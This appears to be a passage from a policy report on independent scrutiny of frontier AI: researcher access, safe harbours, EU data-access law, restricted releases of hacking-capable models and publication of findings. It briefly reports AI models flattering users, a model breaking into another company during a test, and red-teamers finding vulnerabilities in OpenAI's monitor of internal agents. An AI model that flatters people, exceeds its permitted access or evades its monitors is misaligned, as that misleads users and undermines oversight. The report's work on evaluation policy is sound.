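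Developers can also set the security standard so high that nobody meets it. METR could respond to its security incidents by hiring a security lead and paying outside specialists, but a university group with four researchers probably couldn't. Such a group would have far less to protect if it worked on the developer's own secure systems, though this would take some of the developer's staff time.

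## Opening models and usage data to outside researchers

Academics, journalists, civil-society groups and independent testers also study AI systems in the public interest, though nobody has appointed them to do so. They ask questions that appointed evaluators often skip, such as whether a chatbot gives some patients worse advice than others. Most start with an ordinary customer account.

### What a public account can show

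People can find faults in a model using only an ordinary account. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes how academics later measured the wider problem. Leading models endorsed users' actions more often than human reviewers did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments, a single flattering exchange made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

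It is much harder to find out how common a fault is and whom it affects. To study whether health chatbots treat people differently, Gorijavolu and colleagues invented patients who differed in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccines and reproduction into longer conversations. They met five obstacles.

- Simple factual questions produced stable answers, which hid flattery that emerged only as a conversation went on.
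- The chatbots' websites didn't disclose whether answers depended on location, cookies, earlier chats or subscription level. Sessions did not always reset cleanly either, so the team couldn't trace a difference to one cause.
- Terms of service, limits on the number of requests and software that detects bots all restricted large-scale testing.
- A reply can be accurate and still reassure a patient too much. Human reviewers apply different standards to this, and an AI judge may share the tested model's taste for agreeable answers.
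- The products changed without version numbers, so nobody could repeat a test on the same system.

Researchers can send questions through the API instead, which makes testing easier to standardise. But the API may lack the consumer product's memory, cookies and safety filters, so tests could miss a bias that depends on them. The paper doesn't measure how often any group of patients gets worse advice, so it is better evidence about researchers' access than about how chatbots behave. Two of its proposed remedies look easy to carry out. Developers could name the kinds of user information that affect health answers, and they could number each version and list its changes.

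### Terms of service and the fear of a ban

Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* criticized leading companies' terms for prohibiting outside research on safety and trustworthiness. The terms barred anyone from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (getting round the safeguards with carefully written prompts), even to assess a threat to national security.

Breaking such terms is generally a breach of contract rather than a crime. A company can still close the account, block the researcher's internet address, send a legal threat or sue. Closing the account probably deters researchers most, because it takes the company almost no effort and ends the study at once.

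It is hard to tell how much research these threats have prevented. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of chilled research would help the case for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). That suggests advocates had few examples, but the effect could still be large, because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record.

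### Safe harbours since 2024

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or the loss of their accounts. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. The proposal behind it, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, asked companies for two voluntary commitments, not to sue over such research and not to close accounts because of it. Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid causing harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* specifies that the protection should hold even when the research exposes a company to criticism.

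According to the proposal, researchers needed this because many had to choose between waiting for access programmes that didn't respond and risking their accounts. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal promise to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking for both commitments. They want protection only for researchers who can show, if a dispute arises, that their work followed published rules. They point out that a company can use its own website to permit testing and promise not to retaliate, without waiting for a law.

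The same month, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any terms that would interfere with that research. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and to confirm on request that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. Researchers can lose protection if they withhold findings until someone pays, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a rival.

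The text protects researchers more clearly from lawsuits than from account bans. It lifts the terms that would usually justify a ban, but the company never expressly agrees to keep the account open. The protection also applies to research "reported to us", so a journalist who publishes first may not qualify. Researchers must use their findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. A study of people wrongly refused loans by a bank's model might not count, because the user is the bank rather than the applicants.

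Companies that adopt HackerOne's framework can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no company that has done so, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling their own programmes more tightly. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith security research as testing only to find a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists, and may not disclose it to anyone else without notice from Anthropic, which says it wants only to coordinate the timing. These rules are reasonable for a flaw in a login page, but the policy probably doesn't cover a study of flattery or racial bias in a model.

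American law offers researchers little more protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In 2024 the head of the Copyright Office advised against exempting AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she reasoned that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from the ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes this as partly good news, because it implies that several common techniques don't violate the ban at all. Even with an exemption, companies could still have closed researchers'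 accounts.

### Company access programmes

Researchers who want more access than the public has can apply to the developer. OpenAI selects applicants for a network of outside testers and commissions them for particular jobs. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. It also takes applications for a separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic let three outside teams work with its automated summaries of Claude conversations this year. In each case the company decides whom to admit and what they receive.

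Companies can also withdraw the access they offer. X, formerly Twitter, ended free academic access to its research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, points out that this happened while governments were introducing new protections for children, whose effects now need to be measured. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce report on the subject. After gathering evidence for a year, the taskforce found that researchers still faced significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

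AI developers seldom have to explain why they refuse researchers access. Refusals by social media companies are easier to study, because EU law gives researchers a right to some of the companies' data.

### The EU's right to platform data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to access these companies' data to study what the Act calls systemic risks, such as harm to elections, children, mental health or fundamental rights.

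#### Data that anyone can see

Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which still decides whether to grant access, though refusing can be illegal.

The Commission fined X partly because it had turned down researchers who belonged to no institution and researchers outside the EU. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that neither is a lawful reason to refuse access, and that X's fees also restricted research unlawfully. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision also means that platforms can't ban scraping (copying public pages automatically) by contract. European researchers therefore have something close to a legal safe harbour for collecting this kind of data.

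Companies still handle researchers' applications very differently. According to the media scholar Axel Bruns, a tracker at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, to which researchers report their own results, showed that X had rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters. Researchers who had a bad experience may be more likely to report it, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large gap between the two companies.

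#### Data inside the company

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives as examples exposure logs, which record what each user saw, and moderation records. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' experiments on their own users. Access under Article 40(4) opened in late October 2025.

1. The researcher applies through a Commission website, with a separate application for each platform.
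2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application. Researchers may file with the coordinator in their own country, but it gives only an opinion. The coordinator where the platform has its EU base decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has to comply, but it can ask for changes if it doesn't hold the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.
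5. The coordinator monitors how the researcher uses the data and can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm behind Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven things an applicant must prove: affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate data security, a need for the data and period requested, a purpose connected with systemic risk, and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. The affiliation rule excludes most journalists and independent testers.

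The Irish coordinator applied these criteria strictly to a request from Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request covered reported posts and the company's internal rules for enforcing its standards. The three researchers worked at two Dutch universities, and two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They applied on the day the website opened. Almost four months later the coordinator refused, having found that they failed five of the seven criteria.

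When Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for data, one failure was simply that their proof of employment wasn't in an official language of the Irish authority. Others concerned security, commercial independence and the amount of data. *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) concludes that an application is a legal filing that needs a university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff, and that the researchers had treated it too much like a grant proposal. They still think the burden suits such sensitive data. A small civil-society group may not be able to bear it, though a large university can.

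By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

Later accounts conflict over whether any researchers have been granted vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on 4 September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using it to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Twelve days later Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reported a conference speaker as saying that coordinators had approved no applications. AlgorithmWatch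 did file a request in the first week, to learn how many people still visit websites after a search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken that request for an approval. Even if they are right, the procedure has produced very little data in a year.

#### When the right reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties applying from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), so researchers can't yet use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to ask Anthropic for data about Claude.

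It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the right of access covers. The designation is based on its search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Researchers could then ask for records that bear on whether ChatGPT worsens users' mental health. Otherwise, they may get little beyond data on how it chooses and cites sources. OpenAI has an interest in the narrower reading, which the first applications will probably test.

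Another difficulty is deciding what counts as public data, since ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, whereas a post on X is visible to everyone. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that Article 40(12) covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but it is uncertain whether the article protects a researcher who sends ChatGPT thousands of automated questions.

Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application for internal data, so someone who applies in the first week of January might wait until late April for a decision, and longer for the data. Article 40 also gives a right to data but not to a model, so it wouldn't let a researcher test a version without safeguards. It is also unlikely to cover models that only OpenAI's staff use, since the risks in question come from a service offered to the public.

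### Who should decide on access

Gatekeepers exist to prevent the misuse of data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's app collected data on millions of Facebook users for a political consultancy. Platforms have since argued that researchers can't be trusted with sensitive data, though Bruns notes that the platforms regularly sell the same data to customers.

A neutral intermediary could vet researchers and host the data for both sides. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network that studies disinformation, tested this in a pilot. EDMO (2024) describes preparing a dataset with a guide to its contents, setting up a secure place to analyse it, and checking applicants' affiliations, conflicts of interest, funding and publication plans. EDMO found that researchers need a way to update their applications, and that the process for supplying data matters as much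 as the vetting. Being able to update its application might have helped Goanta's team, since a translated document would have removed one of its five failures.

| Gatekeeper | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows its data; can say yes quickly | Can refuse likely critics or close the programme |
| A regulator, as under Article 40(4) | Can compel the company; applies published criteria | Slow, short of staff, closed to most journalists |
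| A neutral intermediary, as in the EDMO pilot | Has no stake in the findings; can serve many small teams | Can't compel the company; needs steady funding |

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* lists six requirements for outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Company programmes are weakest on independence, because researchers, like evaluators, hope to be invited back. Applying through the regulator leaves researchers much more independent but takes far more resources, both from applicants and from the Irish office that handles most cases.

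The best arrangement would probably have a regulator order the company to supply data, and an intermediary check research plans, keep the data secure and help small groups with the paperwork. GESIS, a German social science institute, already advises applicants. Nobody has yet given an intermediary all of these jobs for a frontier developer, and it would have to win the trust of companies that hadn't chosen it.

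### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders don't need permission to study it. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which led the effort, signed a letter supporting such models. One of its arguments was that many outsiders can examine them and find vulnerabilities (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Some signatories profit when more people run AI models, but this argument is correct, if incomplete. Anthropic didn't sign. It replied that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban.

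A researcher who downloads a model gets the white-box access that developers rarely grant to outsiders. A university team can read the activations, train the model further and remove its refusals without asking permission, and no company can cut the team off by closing an account. The downloaded copy also never changes, so another team can repeat the experiment exactly, which Gorijavolu and colleagues couldn't offer for any of the chatbots they studied. Goyal and colleagues' work on detecting lies depended on downloaded models.

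But researchers can't learn from a model's weights how a health app built on it uses a patient's location or remembers earlier chats. Results from open models may not apply to closed ones either, since Goyal's results differed even between open models.

Developers who publish a model's weights don't have to publish its training data. Stanford HAI complained in its brief that companies were secretive about this data and did not release evaluations that others could reproduce. The missing data matters most to anyone searching a model for a hidden objective, as the teams did in the 2025 auditing game.

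Usage records are even harder to get. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it holds records of the conversations, and a regulator can demand some of them. But when thousands of companies and individuals run their own copies of a model, no one, including the developer, has all the records. A researcher who wanted to know how often teenagers ask an open model about suicide would have to approach each company that runs it, and would still miss everyone who runs it on a home computer.

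## Deciding fairly who may use a restricted model

A developer can choose who uses a model only if it keeps the weights private. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that were unusually good at hacking. Such a model can find flaws in a bank's software, which the bank could fix or a criminal could use to break in. A restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender and who gets access first.

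### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

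Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. In June Anthropic invited another 150, based in more than 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists power, water, telecoms and healthcare among the industries Anthropic was trying to reach, because the first group had included few of them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the approach to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019, when safety fears also drew attention to a model that few people could use. A restricted release does advertise the model, but in this case software maintainers had real flaws to patch.

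OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three tiers, with fewer refusals at each higher tier. Anthropic and OpenAI now both take applications through tiered schemes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme describe these schemes.

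| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | What applicants show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Identity and a description of their work; organisations also confirm basic security controls |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing attack code | Stricter controls, background checks and a record of such work |
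| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | The same controls and more, plus authority to test those systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Identity, trustworthiness and intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised testing and research | Further approval, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

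Anthropic and OpenAI treat individuals differently. A volunteer who maintains free software can get Anthropic's strongest models through Defense Access, with some safeguards relaxed. Individuals can't apply for OpenAI's Red tier, and its Blue tier doesn't reduce refusals on the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI does say that buying its services won't guarantee approval, and that it considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

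Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days. The rules contain no commitment to explain a refusal and no mention of an appeal to anyone outside the team that made it.

### The US government's part

President Trump's 2 June executive order on voluntary reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also invited developers to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

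Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic couldn't comply without disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government was responding to a narrow method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and that this method revealed only flaws that other public models could also find. The government's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

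The government restored access in stages. In late June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the government vetted them. OpenAI also said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

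*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 17 July 2026) reported that future restricted releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. The White House denied that it approved releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". CNBC relied on anonymous sources and named no company that the government had turned down, so the extent of the government's control in July is uncertain. But after the June order, a developer would have had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

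The administration finished a framework for these decisions in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that had read the rules were large, and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Many companies badly wanted to be trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found little clarity about how to become one.

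### What a place on the list is worth

*Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) compares the main ways of choosing who gets an organ or a vaccine and concludes that no single principle is enough. Some of its reasoning applies to restricted models, but a kidney can go to only one patient, while a model can serve many users if there is enough computing time.

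Developers limit how many organisations can use a restricted model mainly because each one adds risk and takes staff time to vet. Suppose every approved organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting a criminal use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 39%, and with 200 it would be about 87%. A developer can therefore justify a short list, but it should be able to tell a refused applicant what risk that applicant would add, or admit that it lacks the staff to find out.

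Access to a restricted model is also most valuable early on, while attackers lack an equivalent. A company that gets in first may gain an advantage over its competitors as well as over criminals, which gives applicants a commercial reason to describe themselves as defenders.

### Seven ethical considerations

#### Preventing misuse

The case for caution is that the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. If a hospital loses its records because a developer approved a careless user, the benefits to other users don't compensate the hospital's patients. A refused applicant usually suffers only a delay.

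A restriction protects people only while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. The best open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, and in July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released a model that largely matched the general performance of Fable and GPT-5.6. The White House's plan to vet AI models would exempt cheaper open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Once attackers have an open model of similar skill, the restriction mostly holds back people who obey rules. This is a good reason to give every restriction an end date, after which the developer has to justify it again.

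#### Helping those who can protect the most people

If only 50 organisations can have a model, choosing the 50 whose software the most people depend on should prevent the most harm. Ethicists accept similar reasoning in a pandemic, when nurses may get a vaccine early so that they can treat others. Anthropic began with makers of operating systems, browsers and network equipment for the same reason.

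If followed strictly, the principle would always put a small hospital behind a large software firm, even though an attack on either could kill people. The large firm may also need access less. With hundreds of security engineers, it might have found its worst flaws anyway, so a place may do more good at an organisation that has none. The executive order partly accounts for this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including restricted models where appropriate.

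#### Equal treatment of applicants

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that when people have equal claims to something, those claims should be satisfied equally. When there isn't enough to share, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance. On this view, a developer that picks its business partners over equally safe and useful strangers wrongs the strangers, even if the partners use the model well.

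Applicants rarely have equal claims, though, and identical rules can favour the rich. For Red Team Access, a company can prove that it takes security seriously with a recognised certificate or a year-old programme that pays people for reporting flaws. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations must have been registered for a year, and needs two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Each requirement has an obvious purpose, but together they exclude some skilled people who have never needed a certificate. Accepting applicants in the order they apply is no fairer, because well-connected firms hear about a scheme first.

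#### The claims of those who bear the risk

Most people whom a restricted model could harm will never apply to use it. Bank customers, patients and people who rely on a power grid are affected by a developer's decisions about who may use the model. One democratic principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it, which would mean giving such people seats on the panel that chooses users.

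Robert Goodin, who defends this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), points out that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so the principle seems to give everyone a vote on everything. A developer can't poll the world before approving a water company's access. It could appoint a few people to speak for patients or customers, but they might know little about software and would have no clear mandate from those they represent. They could still usefully question a developer that had overlooked a group.

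#### Fairness between countries

The same browsers and operating systems run everywhere, so people in Kenya face attacks through flaws that an American company could have fixed. They had no vote on whether an American developer should build the model. Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness. The June order excluded Anthropic's own foreign engineers without excluding untrustworthy Americans.

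However, a government has special duties to its own citizens, and a foreign agency might use the model for spying. *An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation* (Emanuel et al., 2020) addresses a similar conflict over Covid vaccines. It allows countries to put their own people first, but only until the disease is under control at home. A similar rule here might give domestic defenders a short head start, then give others access on published terms.

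Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it. Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) points out that the June order came while the administration was trying to sell American AI abroad and other countries were already growing frustrated with American technology. Leicht told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. Access remained uncertain after the order was lifted because, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted, the Commerce Department can still withdraw it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts safety efforts worldwide.

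#### Avoiding concentrated power

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. An organisation whose security depends on a developer's goodwill is in this position. It may hesitate to criticise the developer, and the same would be true of a government that decided who had access.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that unpublished rules would allow a president, for example, to secretly let the Republican Party use a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. The think tank, which leans Democratic and is critical of Trump, doesn't allege that this has happened, and it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It is concerned that no rule would prevent or reveal such abuse, which would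 be equally true under a president it supported.

It is better to limit the gatekeeper's power by restricting its discretion, through published criteria, fixed terms and someone else who can overturn its decisions, than by giving the model to more people. Wider access would spread power, but some of the new users will use the model to attack others. A criminal group with a strong hacking model also has power over people who can't hold it to account.

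#### Public reasons and a right of appeal

Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied how health insurers decide which treatments to cover. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they argued that people who will never agree on principles can still accept a decision as legitimate if the decision-maker meets four conditions. It must publish its reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, allow appeals and revision in light of new evidence, and answer to someone who enforces the first three conditions. Under these conditions, an applicant refused access to a restricted model can get a mistake corrected, and outsiders can notice if the same kind of applicant keeps being refused.

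None of the 2026 arrangements meets all four conditions. The companies publish criteria, but their rules do not describe an independent appeal. The government gave Anthropic no specific reasons in its letter of 12 June, and the executive order creates no enforceable rights. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts for any government restriction.

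Security officials could reply that detailed reasons would teach attackers how to pass the vetting, and that an appeal might last longer than the head start. Both points support limiting what applicants learn and how long they have, but not denying them an appeal, because a reviewer with security clearance can examine secret evidence and decide within days.

### Four applicants for two places

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a new model that finds software flaws. The developer has enough staff to vet and supervise two more users for the next 90 days, but four applicants want access. All figures in this example are invented.

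- A large bank with 30 million customers has strict security and a big team that already finds many flaws without help.
- A volunteer maintains a free program that runs on devices used by 400 million people, and works alone on a home laptop.
- An allied government's security agency protects water and power for 10 million people. It also hacks foreign targets, and it refuses to let the developer log what it does.
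- A university group studies flaws in medical devices used by 5 million patients and publishes its methods. It has reasonable security and students from several countries.

To estimate how many people each applicant could protect, the developer multiplies the number who depend on the applicant's software by the increase in the chance that a serious flaw gets fixed before an attack. The estimate is 1.5 million people for the bank if the increase is 5 percentage points, 40 million for the volunteer if it is 10, 2 million for the agency if it is 20, and 0.5 million for the university if it is 10. The agency would overtake the volunteer only if the volunteer's increase were below half a percentage point instead of 10, which could happen if the volunteer had no time to write fixes.

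| Consideration | Order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Bank, university, volunteer, agency | The agency attacks others and refuses logging |
| Protecting the most people | Volunteer, agency, bank, university | The estimates above |
| Equal treatment | No order | Everyone who is safe enough gets the same chance |
| Claims of those at risk | Agency, volunteer, university, bank | Citizens abroad had no say over the model; the bank can compensate its customers |
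| Fairness between countries | Agency, volunteer, then the other two | Only the agency is foreign, but the volunteer's program runs everywhere |
| Avoiding concentrated power | University, volunteer, bank, agency | The first two have little power and share their results |
| Reasons and appeal | No order | This governs how the decision is made |

People could dispute some of these orders. Someone who cares about patients might put the university first on the claims of those at risk. The volunteer comes first or second in four of the five orders but third on misuse, because of the laptop. The agency comes first in two orders and last in two. No neutral formula can settle how much each consideration should count, so the parties need a procedure that each could accept without giving up its own view.

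1. The developer publishes a minimum safety standard and the method for estimating benefits before anyone applies.
2. A panel that includes outsiders checks each applicant against the standard. If an applicant fails, the panel first looks for a safeguard that would solve the problem.
3. The first place goes to the safe applicant who could protect the most people.
4. A lottery among the remaining safe applicants decides the second place, with chances in proportion to the estimated benefits.
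5. Each applicant gets written reasons and can appeal within five days to a reviewer who took no part in the decision. Every place expires after 90 days.

The volunteer fails the standard at first but passes after agreeing to work in a secure workspace on the developer's servers, and gets the first place. The bank and the university enter the lottery, where the bank has a 75% chance and the university 25%.

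The agency doesn't qualify for access because it won't accept logging. The panel can still offer it help without giving it the model. An approved security firm could use the model to examine the water system's software and give the agency the findings, much as Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude for customers who see only reviewed results. The firm would also report each flaw to the software's makers, so that the agency couldn't keep it secret for use in an attack. The agency may dislike showing its weaknesses to a foreign company, but it can accept logging instead.

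The lottery lowers the expected total of people protected by only about 0.6%, from 41.5 million to 41.25 million. Someone who cares only about protecting the most people would still object, since the bank could protect three times as many people as the university. The lottery also gives the university a chance, which a pure ranking would not, though someone who cares most about equal treatment would object to the uneven odds. The process addresses worries about misuse with a standard that no amount of benefit can override, and worries about power with outsiders on the panel and places that expire.

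The procedure would work less well if the benefits were closer or the estimates less certain, because the developer could then help a favoured customer win the first place by adjusting a few percentages. To prevent this, the panel could treat close estimates as ties and draw lots for both places. The bank could not appeal merely because it lost the draw, but it could challenge the 5 percentage points used to set its odds.

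## Deciding who sees the findings

Findings about an AI system are only useful if they reach someone who can act on them. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers needed to know exactly how each attack worked so that they could stop it. Customers and voters needed much less detail, and a thief could have used the engineers' version, so a single text could not safely give every reader enough detail.

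### What each reader needs

| Reader | What the reader can do | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Fix the fault | Full technical detail, quickly |
| The developer's board | Delay a release, replace managers, pay for more safety work | Unedited conclusions, and any dispute between evaluators and managers |
| The regulator | Order changes, impose fines or suspend a model, where the law allows | The full report and the evidence behind it |
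| Other developers | Look for the same fault in their own systems | The type of fault, without the first developer's secrets |
| Customers | Limit what an agent can reach, or switch supplier | Which products the finding covers, and what to do until there is a fix |
| The public | Vote, sue, campaign or stop using a product | The conclusions, how sure the evaluators are and what they couldn't check |

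The developer's staff usually have to see a finding first, because only they can fix the fault. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use in the meantime, but it needs a fixed limit, or a developer could prevent publication by never finishing the repair. A finding that a company's safety argument is weak gives attackers nothing to use, so it doesn't justify the same delay.

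Directors need a version of the findings that managers haven't edited, since the managers may be at fault. Transluce will give the complete findings of its OpenAI pilot to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a dispute to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it.

Findings should also reach other developers, who often have the same faults. In August 2026 Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. A spokesperson blamed the same test environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular had worked with both Meta and Anthropic. A quick warning about a shared fault lets the next developer check its own tests, and it needn't reveal anything about the first developer's model. Direct testing between rivals would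 reveal more. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's models. Each would have learned the other's weaknesses.

The public can't order a developer to do anything, but its reaction can matter. NPR reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic raised concerns about AI automating its own development, and that some people in the field are now calling for regulation. But because of Anthropic's redactions, a legislator who wants to act on those calls has to rely on METR's judgement.

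### The autumn 2026 dispute over publication

On 12 September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Dario Amodei gave a reason in an essay that day. Anthropic's own safety documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

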